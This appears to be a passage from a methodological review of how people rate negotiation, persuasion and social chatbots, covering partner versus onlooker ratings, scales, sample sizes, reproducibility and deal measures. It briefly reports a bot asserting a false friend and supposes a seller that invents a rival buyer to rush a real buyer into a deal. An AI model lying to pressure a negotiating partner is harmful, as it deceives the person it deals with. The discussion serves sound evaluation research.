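The readers could judge correctness better because they saw the speaker's list, which the partner couldn't see. He, Balakrishnan and colleagues call the partners' correctness scores "a mere guess". The readers gave Rule 4.4 and people 4.3, because Rule never said anything false, while people made careless mistakes. DynoNet got 4.1. In one published game it claims to have a friend who likes both mornings and the outdoors, although no one on its list does.

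This evidence applies only partly to bargaining. A player looking for a mutual friend has good reason to appreciate a helpful partner, but a buyer may resent a seller who bargains well.

### What readers miss

Svikhnushina and Pu used a much larger set of conversations. Crowd workers had already role-played 480 emotional situations, half of them happy and half unhappy, with each of four chatbots, and had rated the chatbots on qualities such as empathy, politeness and likeability. Svikhnushina and Pu then had three new workers read each conversation and rate it using the same questions.

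The readers' scores correlated with the users' scores at only 0.32 for single conversations (dialogue-level correlation), but at 0.97 for averages over whole systems (system-level correlation). System-level correlation is normally higher because averaging cancels out differences between individual raters.

The Pearson correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, and a single chatbot that is far better or worse than the rest can make it high. This probably happened here, because the readers' ratings reliably separated only one chatbot from the others. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the systems, was 0.61 and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). That p-value fits a calculation with eight points, which would be four chatbots, each in happy and unhappy situations.

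The users' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, and this affected some chatbots more than others. Neither effect was detectable in the readers' ratings.

Svikhnushina and Pu gave the same conversations to GPT-4, and its ratings were closer to the users' than the human readers' ratings were. Its Spearman correlation with the users was 0.58 for single conversations and 0.83 for systems. GPT-4 had detailed instructions, so the comparison with the human readers isn't quite equal. But GPT-4 hadn't taken part in the conversations either, so the transcripts must have contained more evidence about the users' opinions than the human readers used.

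Finch and Choi compared users' ratings of conversations with an expert's. They took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university competition for chatbots, with 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers, who had over three years of experience in dialogue research, then rated all 100. Agreement between the expert and the users, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.13. It rose only to 0.22 when they reduced the scale to low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5).

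This expert was harsher than the users, rating 56 conversations as low compared with the users' 40, and giving only three a 5. Zhou and colleagues' readers, by contrast, were more generous than the partners, so onlookers are not always kinder. Finch and Choi call their evidence preliminary. With a single expert, we also can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from being an onlooker and how much from that person's taste.

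Onlookers don't do much better when they can see and hear the user. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, used recordings of people chatting in Japanese with an animated character whose lines a hidden human operator selected. After the chat, 60 participants watched their own video and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Five outsiders watched the same videos and rated how much the participant seemed to enjoy each exchange. The correlation between a participant's ratings and the outsiders' averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.79, apparently because some people show their feelings much more than others do.

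Komatani and colleagues also had 155 participants and the outsiders answer 18 questions about each conversation, such as whether it was boring, awkward or friendly. The correlation between the participants' and outsiders' answers averaged 0.34. A single underlying scale accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers but only 48% in the participants'. Komatani and colleagues conclude that the outsiders went by a simple good or bad impression, essentially the halo effect, while the participants had more complicated feelings. However, unlike the participants' figures, the outsiders' figures are averages of five people. Averaging removes individual quirks, so it would make the outsiders' answers look simpler even if each outsider had complicated views.

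Users and onlookers agree least about style. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues had crowd workers talk to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rate, among other things, how similar the system's style was to their own. Three readers then rated 96 of the conversations. Numaya and colleagues call the users' ratings "subjective" and the readers' "objective", which is misleading because both are opinions. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was -0.28 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.01 for conversations about factual topics, and neither differs significantly from zero.

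In one of these conversations, a user describes preparing a tax return in rather formal language, and the system answers with "Ah, taxes!" and "huh?". The user later becomes more casual too. The user rated the similarity of their styles 2 out of 5, but the readers' average was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the system, while the readers noticed that the two ended up sounding alike. In another conversation, about a surprise birthday party, the user gave a 5 and the readers averaged 2.67. The user was delighted and the system expressed delight too, which may have mattered more to the user than the difference in wording.

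The users' ratings of similarity correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation, at 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. The readers' ratings of similarity had no clear relation to the users' liking. We would conclude from the users' ratings alone that style matters a great deal to them, and from the readers' alone that it hardly matters. The correlation in the users' ratings could be partly a halo effect, since people may think that a chatbot they like talks as they do.

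### A bot that tries to change behaviour

The moderator bot in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to persuasion than these chatbots, none of which was trying to get anything from the user. Participants played the author of a controversial comment in a heated Reddit discussion, and the bot tried to make them more cooperative and respectful. Each side sent three messages. Afterwards, the participant answered questions about the bot, and four other people read each conversation and answered the same questions.

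Three of the bots used GPT-4 with different instructions, and two used an older dialogue model. Participants and observers gave similar scores for whether the bot was fair and made specific suggestions. But observers scored all three GPT-4 bots significantly lower than participants did on whether the bot had made the participant more cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues conclude that what the participants wrote didn't reveal how much influence they had felt.

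We would expect this result if the two raters had different evidence. An onlooker can see fairness and specific advice in the bot's messages, but influence happens in the person who reads them. However, the participants were playing a part and may have exaggerated the influence because they knew what the bot was supposed to achieve. Neither set of ratings shows whether anyone would have behaved better afterwards.

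The observers' scores for the older model went up, so the gap between the bots' scores narrowed. Readers also saw smaller differences than partners did in Zhou and colleagues' study and in the mutual-friend game. Inattention might explain some of this. Readers who skim give much the same score to everything, and enough of them will bring the averages of good and bad systems closer together.

In at least one study, taking part in a conversation made no measurable difference to how people rated it. *Ouvia* (2026) tested speech translation and used replacement raters for some participants who dropped out before rating their conversations. The 1,358 ratings by original speakers and 380 by replacements differed by only 0.009 points after allowing for translation quality and other factors (p = 0.873). This supports using replacements when only the average matters, but it doesn't show that a speaker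 and a replacement would agree about the same conversation. An outsider may also find it easier to judge whether a translation was usable than whether a seller was persuasive.

### Are partners the better judges?

Finch and Choi argue that only the user can say whether a social conversation succeeded. They think outsiders can only guess at the user's satisfaction by projecting their own opinions. Svikhnushina and Pu also recommend prioritizing users' ratings. It is less clear that the same holds for bargaining and persuasion.

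The argument starts from the idea that an agent is good if it has the right effect on the person it talks to. This is plausible for a chatbot meant to be pleasant or comforting, and for a persuader if we want to know whether someone felt persuaded. It is less plausible for other qualities. Whether a counter-offer was wise depends on what the seller stood to gain, and the people who scored offers for *ASTRA* could judge this without being the opponent. Whether an agent told the truth depends on the facts, which the readers in the mutual-friend game could check but the partners could not.

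The argument also depends on the partner having evidence that isn't in the transcript, and Komatani and colleagues' study is good support for this. Their five outsiders rated the conversations fairly consistently with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how reliable their combined answers are, was between 0.81 and 0.88). Their ratings still matched the participants' poorly, so careless rating by the outsiders can't be the main reason for the mismatch.

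Researchers can, however, give readers some of the information they lack. In a price negotiation, they could tell readers the buyer's target price and ask the buyer to note, before each reply, what price now seems acceptable. The buyer's irritation is harder to convey.

Whether taking part gives an advantage may also depend on who takes part. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), language models negotiated with each other and then guessed what mattered most to the other side. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Models that had only read someone else's negotiation did about equally well. That isn't surprising, since a model that negotiates in writing has little to go on except the text. The result is a reason to doubt that a language model becomes a better judge by playing the buyer, but it doesn't show that a person would gain nothing from taking part.

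Another assumption is that readers can't work out the partner's opinion from what they do see. Here the evidence is mixed. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, a large part of the problem was that the readers disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for their overall ratings was 0.11. If we treat this as the reliability of one reader, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three:

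3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27

A measure with a reliability of 0.27 can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than about 0.52, the square root of 0.27. The readers' 0.32 is therefore over half of what was possible, if Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the three ratings. This rough calculation suggests that more readers, or more careful ones, would have come closer to the users' ratings. Carelessness does seem to have been a problem, since Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the submitted assignments. GPT-4's better result also fits this explanation.

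Still, GPT-4's success has limits. In Numaya and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings of stylistic similarity had a correlation of only 0.17 with the users' ratings. In Cho and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed slightly better with the observers than with the participants on all four questions. Both results suggest that some of what a partner experiences isn't in the text.

The main advantage of using readers is that many people can rate the same conversation, whereas only one person had it with the bot. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. When readers rated how satisfied the person looking for a film was, the reliability was 0.30 for a single reader and 0.69 for the average of about five. For how human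 the recommender seemed, the figures were only 0.12 and 0.41.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers compared 22 debaters in pairs. They agreed only weakly about who was more persuasive (an alpha of 0.188), but the overall ranking was stable.

Readers can agree with one another and still disagree with the conversation partner. Müller and colleagues told their readers to imagine being the person who wanted a film, but had no ratings from the people who really did. All five readers could therefore agree that this person was satisfied and be wrong. Komatani and colleagues' outsiders show that onlookers can be consistent with one another and still be mistaken.

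The last assumption is that partners report their experience accurately. This is hard to check because nobody else had the same experience. There is reason to doubt it, since one person gave StanoNet a 5 while complaining about it, and participants in some studies, such as those of Svikhnushina and Pu and of Cho and colleagues, were role-playing. Partners' involvement in the conversation can also affect their ratings. In the mutual-friend game, their ratings of human-likeness depended partly on whether they had won, which has little to do with how human the other player was. In a negotiation, the result affects a buyer even more directly.

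Good partners are also hard to find in large numbers. *METRO* (2026), which presents a method for planning what bargaining and persuasion agents say, used five volunteers from the researchers' own group and their academic colleagues. Each volunteer had twelve conversations with every system. They had dealt with the agent themselves, but there were only five of them, and they may have wanted their colleagues' system to do well.

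Partners seem well placed to rate what the conversation was like for them, including whether they felt pushed, ignored or convinced, but poorly placed to judge whether the agent's claims were true or its offers well chosen. In strategic dialogue, the same message can raise both kinds of question. Suppose a seller invents another buyer who is coming at six, and the real buyer hurries to agree on 38 dollars. The buyer may honestly rate the seller as persuasive, coherent and natural, and only a reader who has seen the seller's private information can tell that the seller lied.

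## How many raters, how many dialogues and which scale

In Zhou and colleagues' study, 50 readers rated FeHED 0.3 points more persuasive than HED. Another 50 readers, given different dialogues, might have rated the two equally or rated HED higher. The chance of that depends on who the raters are, what they see, which scale they use and, often most of all, how many dialogues there are.

### Choosing raters and assigning systems

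Most raters are crowd workers. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that trained experts tend to agree with one another more than crowd workers do, so a study with experts can detect smaller differences. But experts are hard to recruit, and other laboratories can't easily repeat studies that use them. Neither group is necessarily the system's intended audience.

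Experience of rating dialogue systems doesn't obviously make raters more consistent. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, found that crowd workers with such experience agreed with one another less than novices did. They suggest that the experienced workers had preconceived ideas. However, the groups differed in size (7 experienced workers and 33 novices in one case), and the measure of consistency seems to rise with the number of raters. Allowing for group size removes the difference in only one of the four experiments.

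Researchers also have to decide whether each person talks to one system or all of them. Joshi and colleagues gave each buyer one bot, while Zhou and colleagues gave each buyer every bot. With only one bot per buyer, a bot can score well because it happened to get lenient buyers. Differences in leniency mostly cancel out when every buyer talks to every bot, because a harsh buyer is harsh to all of them.

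The disadvantage is that the order then matters. People may judge later systems by comparison with the first one they met, and buyers are more practised, and probably more bored, in their fifth negotiation than in their first. Researchers can vary the order so that each system comes first equally often, which spreads the effect evenly across the systems but doesn't remove it.

Order also matters within a conversation. Smith and colleagues had workers mark each of a chatbot's replies during the chat and then rate the whole conversation. The marks for later replies were more closely related to the final rating, which suggests that people remember the end best. Negotiations usually end with a concession, so a seller who was irritating for ten turns and then dropped the price might get a higher rating than the whole conversation deserved.

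Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online, so they tested all four of their chatbots at the same time. A team that compares this month's ratings of its new system with the old system's score from last year's paper can't rule out this effect.

### Blinding, pay and exclusions

Raters shouldn't know which system the researchers built. This is easy with crowd workers but difficult with colleagues, such as the volunteers who tested METRO. When raters choose between two replies, researchers should also randomize which reply comes first, as Smith and colleagues did. It would also help if whoever decides which conversations to exclude didn't know which system produced them.

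Müller and colleagues paid their readers £3.75 for a task that took a median of about 23 minutes, or a little under £10 an hour. A flat fee gives readers no reason to be more careful than the checks require, and it would give buyers no reason to bargain hard. A bonus for a low price would make buyers bargain more seriously, but it might also make them resent a seller who bargains well.

Most studies exclude some raters. Müller and colleagues included two questions that told the rater which answer to choose, and a conversation of known low quality that any attentive reader should mark down. They also removed people who finished impossibly fast, and dropped 7 of 124 raters in total. A chatbot competition described in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024) included a deliberately poor chatbot to check whether workers could tell it from the others.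 After the filtering, one entry won outright, and a large group were statistically tied for second.

Exclusions can also bias the result. Joshi and colleagues excluded incomplete conversations, but if a bot is so dull that buyers give up on it, this rule removes the evidence against that bot. This could be why so few ratings of HED seem to remain.

Researchers who choose an exclusion rule after seeing the scores may pick the one that favours their own system, perhaps without meaning to. They can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the rules and the planned analysis before collecting any ratings. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024. The remedies it lists for weak human evaluations include preregistration, a pilot study and a check on whether the ranking of systems is stable.

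### Points, numbers and rankings

Researchers use different scales even for the same quality. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* lists nine chatbot papers that rated fluency, and between them they used four scales: 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

Santhanam and Shaikh tested whether the scale matters. They took 50 conversations from Reddit, had three chatbots each write a reply, and asked crowd workers to rate the replies for readability and coherence. They compared four rating methods, each with a different group of 40 workers. One group used a Likert scale with six numbered points. Two groups used magnitude estimation, in which the rater gives any number from 0 to 999 relative to a value assigned to the human reply. That value was always 100 for one group, and a computer calculated it for the other. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst, which they call best-worst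 scaling.

They then calculated two reliability coefficients, consistency and agreement, both with a maximum of 1. Consistency is high if raters see the same differences between replies, even if one rater is always stricter. Agreement is high only if the raters also give the same scores.

| Method | Consistency (readability / coherence) | Agreement (readability / coherence) | Correlation between the two qualities | Average minutes |
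|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point Likert scale | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.10 | 33.0 |
| Number relative to 100 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.79 | 42.8 |
| Number relative to a calculated value | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.77 | 43.0 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.50 | 32.5 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that Likert scales gave the lowest consistency and agreement. Their figures support this only for agreement. The Likert scale tied with ranking on consistency for readability, and it was slightly more consistent than both ranking and the calculated value for coherence. The Likert scale's main weakness here was that some people used higher numbers than others. A ranking avoids this because nobody can rank everything highly.

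Magnitude estimation relative to 100 looks best, but the correlations between readability and coherence are a reason for caution. Ratings of the two qualities were almost unrelated on a Likert scale but nearly interchangeable with magnitude estimation. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Raters who all start from 100 and adjust a little will agree partly because they share a starting point. Magnitude estimation may therefore have made the ratings more reliable but less valid, and it took raters about ten minutes longer.

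### Which method can tell two chatbots apart?

Smith and colleagues asked which evaluation method most clearly shows that one chatbot is better than another. They compared BlenderBot, which they expected to win, with three other chatbots. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second was a much smaller model. The third was the same size as BlenderBot but was not trained on dialogue datasets.

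Crowd workers chose between two possible replies at each turn, chose between two finished conversations, marked each reply of a single chatbot, or rated a single chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation. In a fifth method, they compared conversations that each chatbot had held with itself. The table shows how often BlenderBot won. The ranges cover three questions, about preference, humanness and interest.

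| BlenderBot compared with | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Marking each reply | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% |
| Smaller model | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% |
| Version without dialogue training | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% |

No method was best every time. Smith and colleagues think that a difference in length is much easier to notice when two texts are side by side. Replies that make no sense in context may be most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Judging whole conversations was the best way to detect the slight difference between BlenderBot and the smaller model.

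A higher win rate doesn't always mean a better evaluation method. Smith and colleagues assumed that BlenderBot was the better chatbot, so a method that favours replies just because they are long would look sensitive in the first comparison. For the per-turn methods, they also credited each conversation to whichever chatbot won more turns, which raised one win rate from 82% to 93% without any new judgements.

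Choosing between replies would be awkward in a negotiation. The reply that the worker chooses becomes part of the conversation, which then mixes two systems, so the final price can't be attributed to either. A buyer choosing between "I can do 38" and "I can do 32" also has a reason to pick the lower price, which comes from the worse negotiator. Choosing between finished transcripts avoids both problems if the reader has no stake in the price.

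Comparing chatbots in pairs also took more paid work than testing them one at a time. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, each pair took about 6 hours per question, while testing one chatbot took 4.4 hours for all three questions together. At those rates, comparing five sellers, which make ten pairs, on three questions would take about 180 hours, and testing them one at a time would take about 22. These are the hours the researchers happened to use, not the minimum for a clear result, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. However, the ratings from 1 to 5 varied more than the other measures when the researchers split their data into smaller experiments.

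### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Pairwise choices produce a table of who beat whom. The Bradley-Terry model turns this table into one score for each system. It assigns every system a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose readers compare transcripts from three sellers, A, B and C. They prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B to C in 20 of 30. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6/8 is 75% and 2/3 is 67%. Strengths of 12, 4 and 2 would fit equally well, because only the ratios matter. The model also predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%, even though nobody has compared them.

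Now suppose readers do compare A with C, and A wins only 15 of 30 comparisons. No three strengths can match all these results. The usual fitting method finds the strengths that make each seller's expected total of wins equal its actual total. Here they are about 1.86 for A, 1.06 for B and 1 for C. The ranking is still A, B, C, but these strengths give A a 65% chance of beating C, although A won half of their comparisons.

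The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score can describe a seller against every rival. This may be wrong for persuasion, where an emotional appeal could look warm beside a dry argument and manipulative beside a frank one. Researchers who publish these scores should therefore also publish the table of wins.

A stable ranking can take many raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, used the model and found that with five systems, it took about 200 raters and 1,000 sentences to come close to the final ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.95). Negotiation transcripts might need more or fewer, since they are longer and differ in more ways than recordings of single sentences.

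### Low agreement and stable averages

Researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha to show how well their raters agreed. It compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For ratings on a numerical scale, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same dialogue. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever dialogues they belong to.

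Suppose one reader rates three dialogues 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. They differ by one point every time, so the mean squared difference between their ratings is 1. Over all 15 possible pairs of the six ratings, it is 2.2. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 1/2.2, or about 0.55, which is below the usual threshold of 0.67 for drawing even tentative conclusions. Yet the readers agree perfectly about which dialogue is best and by how much, and differ only in how generously they rate.

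Alpha also falls when the dialogues are all about equally good. If every seller gets 4s and 5s, the disagreement expected by chance is small, and ordinary one-point differences between raters can bring alpha close to zero. This may partly explain low agreement among raters of modern systems.

A low alpha means that one person's rating is a poor guide to the quality of one dialogue. Averages can still be reliable, because individual differences partly cancel out. Müller and colleagues' alphas ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, yet the average rating from about five readers was moderately reliable for most qualities. The stable ranking of the 22 debaters is another example. But averaging can't correct a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for long replies.

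The choice of statistic can make ratings look worse than they are. Müller and colleagues also calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between dialogues. It was 0.00 for 17 of their 18 qualities. They attribute this to differences in strictness between raters, which hid the differences between dialogues. This is hard to accept because alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, as the example above shows, yet it reached 0.28 on the same ratings. Both measures were 0.22 for transparency, the only quality with a nonzero correlation. The zeros probably come from a problem in fitting the statistical model.

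### Why five dialogues are too few

The average rating of a system is uncertain for two reasons. Some of its dialogues go better than others, and people rate the same dialogue differently. With D dialogues for each system and R raters for each dialogue, the variance of the system's average is

(variance between dialogues) / D + (variance between raters) / (D × R)

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average would move if someone repeated the study with new dialogues and new raters.

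Suppose the dialogues differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and ratings of the same dialogue have a standard deviation of 1.0. These assumed figures are realistic, and they imply an alpha of about 0.36/1.36, or 0.26, within the range Müller and colleagues found.

If ten of Zhou and colleagues' 50 readers rated each of a system's five dialogues, the variance of the system's mean rating is 0.36/5 + 1/50 = 0.092, and its standard error is about 0.30. Adding the variances of two systems gives a standard error of about 0.43 for the difference between them. The readers' ratings of FeHED and HED differed by 0.3 points, which is less than one standard error, so the gap could easily be chance.

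| Dialogues per system | Raters per dialogue | Ratings per system | Standard error of one average | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

More raters can't make up for having only five dialogues, because they only make the scores for those five more precise, and the question is how the seller negotiates in general. Ten times as many ratings would reduce the standard error of the difference only from 0.43 to 0.38, which is about the lowest that any number of raters could achieve. Twenty dialogues with one rating each give a slightly smaller standard error than five dialogues with 100 ratings each.

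Zhou and colleagues' ratings allow a more reliable comparison, because each of the 50 buyers had their own conversation with each system. The standard error of a difference is about 0.23, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 0.8-point gap between FeHED and HED, but it could explain the 0.1-point gap between FeHED and the version without act tracking. Chance could also easily explain DialoGraph's 0.08-point lead over HED+Transformer, which comes from about 20 conversations each.

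A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compared four chatbots using 100 conversations with each. Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point, this gave it 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4 points. With the standard deviations assumed earlier in this report and one rating per dialogue, detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take nearly 240 dialogues per system.

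Many studies are too small. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that human evaluations of automatic summaries typically use 50 to 100 texts. When two systems differed by only one or two points out of 100 on an automatic score, statistical power was about 20% with 100 texts and about 50% with 500.

Other studies recommend more raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the most common design at a leading conference in 2019, three workers and 100 items. That design was large enough only if the real difference between systems was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The formula above makes this design look better because it treats every rating as coming from a new person. If the same three people rate everything, they may share a taste for one system's style, and having them rate more dialogues won't correct that. *Improving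 Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in ratings of toxic comments, where accounting for how the same people rate different comments raised the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20.

The best way to divide a budget also depends on what researchers want to calculate. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of models that predict how people will rate a text. Fewer texts with as many as 100 ratings each worked better for measuring the average distance between a model's predictions and the human ratings, while more texts worked better for counting how often one model was closer. Measuring a distance requires an accurate average rating for every text, but comparing two sellers' overall averages doesn't.

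For those overall averages, a fixed number of ratings gives the most precise estimates when each dialogue is rated once. But a negotiation takes more work to produce than to read, and researchers can't calculate alpha with only one rating per dialogue. When the raters are readers, a sensible compromise is to have two or three of them rate each of many dialogues.

### Repeating the studies

Repeating a study is the most direct test of whether its result was due to chance, but few published studies report enough for others to repeat them. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched a leading conference and a journal in language technology for papers from 2018 to 2022 with human evaluations, and found 116 that seemed suitable. Other researchers could have repeated fewer than 5% of these from public information alone. The number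 of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the kind of people they were in 37.

Belz and colleagues then wrote to all 116 sets of authors. Only 39% replied, and only 20 could supply enough detail. The files had often disappeared when a student left. Of the six experiments the team chose to repeat, five turned out to have flaws or errors. The team gave up on exact repetition and decided to standardize the experiments, correct them where necessary, and then run each one twice.

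Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report the results of repeating earlier experiments in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. Some repeats closely matched the original results. When seven people again picked the best and worst of four summaries, the systems' scores were almost identical to the original ones. Other repeats gave very different results. In one study, two people had checked definitions of scientific terms and found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. Two other people repeated the task and found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%.

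Repeating a human evaluation sometimes gives the same ranking but different scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the readability of three sets of questions and answers fell from 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 in the original study to 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat. The order was the same, but the middle set's new score was lower than the worst set's old one, so comparing scores across the two studies could put the sets in the wrong order.

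In the experiments repeated from 2023 to 2025, results were usually closer to the originals when there were more evaluators, when they chose from only a few answers, and when they compared systems instead of scoring each one alone. The experiments were few and varied, so we can't tell which of these features was responsible. Those repeated in 2025 used summaries, paraphrases and other short texts. Ratings by people who have bargained with a system may be harder to reproduce, because every repeat produces different conversations.

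### What a report should state

Readers can estimate the sampling error only if a paper gives the number of dialogues for each system and the number of ratings for each dialogue, both counted after exclusions. The number of raters isn't enough, since 50 raters could have rated 50 dialogues per system or only five.

A paper should also give the exact statements that people rated and the labels on the scale. It should say who the raters were, how much they earned, what they knew, and whether each person rated one system or several, and in what order. If the researchers excluded any conversations, the paper should give the rule they used, when they chose it, and how many conversations it removed from each system. Belz and colleagues recommend recording such details on a standard datasheet called HEDS.

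Papers should report averages with a measure of uncertainty, preferably a confidence interval for the difference between systems, because readers want to know that difference. It would be best to also release a file of the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater and labels for the dialogue and the system, so that other researchers could calculate whatever the paper left out. Such a file for DialoGraph would show how many people rated HED, which readers now have to work out from the decimals.

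## Deals as a measure, and why price and partner opinion diverge

The agreed price of a tyre kit doesn't depend on how strict the raters are, since anyone can read it from the transcript. It is harder to interpret, because a deal can be good for the agent, its partner, both or neither.

### Measuring a deal

Lewis and colleagues used three measures for the game with books, hats and balls. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. An agent's own score is the total value of the items it gets. The third measure is the share of deals that are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could get more without the other getting less. Later studies often add the joint score, the sum of both players' points.

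Suppose the player who values a hat at 3 points and everything else at 1 takes three books, a hat and the ball, for 7 points. The other player gets the second hat, worth 1 point to them. This deal isn't Pareto optimal, because the first player could swap two books and the ball for the second hat and still have 7 points, while the other would go from 1 point to 6.

In the published example, the two people made a deal worth 8 points to the first player and 4 to the second. The deal is Pareto optimal, but it doesn't have the highest joint score. If the first player took only the hats, the scores would be 6 and 8, for a total of 14 instead of 12. The first player has no reason to agree to this, because they would lose 2 points.

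Neither measure is useful when two people negotiate only over price, because the total is always the same and every price is Pareto optimal.

An agent's average score also depends on how researchers count failed negotiations. Lewis and colleagues tested four agents against people. The first imitated human dialogues. The second also practised against a copy of the first, with points as its reward (reinforcement learning). The third simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each message (rollouts), and the fourth used both reinforcement learning and rollouts.

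| Agent | Score, failures count as 0 (agent / person) | Score, deals only (agent / person) | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 / 5.0 | 6.4 / 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both | 4.6 / 4.2 | 8.0 / 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The fourth agent looks like by far the best negotiator if we count only the negotiations that ended in a deal. If we count all of them, it did slightly worse than plain imitation because people walked away from it so often. Walking away earned them nothing, but many preferred that to giving in to an opponent who kept rephrasing the same demand. The imitator it had practised against was much more compliant, and with that partner the fourth agent reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points.

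Current models also close nearly all their deals in tests other than CraigslistBargain. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models buy from simulated suppliers, every model settled at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. The models differed in how much of the bargaining range they kept, from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. Accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50. A high agreement rate can go with poor terms. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5.2 closed 97.6% of its multi-issue deals and Claude Opus 4.5 closed 94.1%, but GPT-5.2's share of the available gain was 0.498 and Claude's was 0.589.

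### The sale price ratio

For prices, Joshi and colleagues used the sale price ratio:

ratio = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listed price − buyer's target)

The ratio is 1 if the seller gets the listed price and 0 if the buyer gets their target. The tyre kit was listed at 40 dollars with a target of 36, so a sale at 38.40 gives 2.4/4, or 0.6. HED's sale at 30 gives −6/4, or −1.5. The utility that He and colleagues use is the same measure on a different scale. A seller's utility is twice the ratio minus 1, which makes it 0 at the midpoint between the two prices.

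The ratio depends heavily on the buyer's target, which the seller never sees. CraigslistBargain also uses targets of 70% and 50% of the listed price, and the same sale at 30 dollars would then have a ratio of about 0.17 or 0.5, respectively, instead of −1.5. A seller can therefore get a bad score partly because it was paired with buyers who had high targets.

The ratio also rarely exceeds 1, because few buyers pay more than the listed price, but it can fall far below 0. A seller who gave the tyre kit away to the buyer with a target of 36 would score −9.

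A few bad deals can therefore dominate the average. If a bot sells nine kits at 38.40 and a tenth at 10, the last sale has a ratio of −6.5, which brings the average down to −0.11 but leaves the median at 0.6. From the average alone, a reader might conclude that the bot usually sells below the buyer's target, although it did so only once in ten sales.

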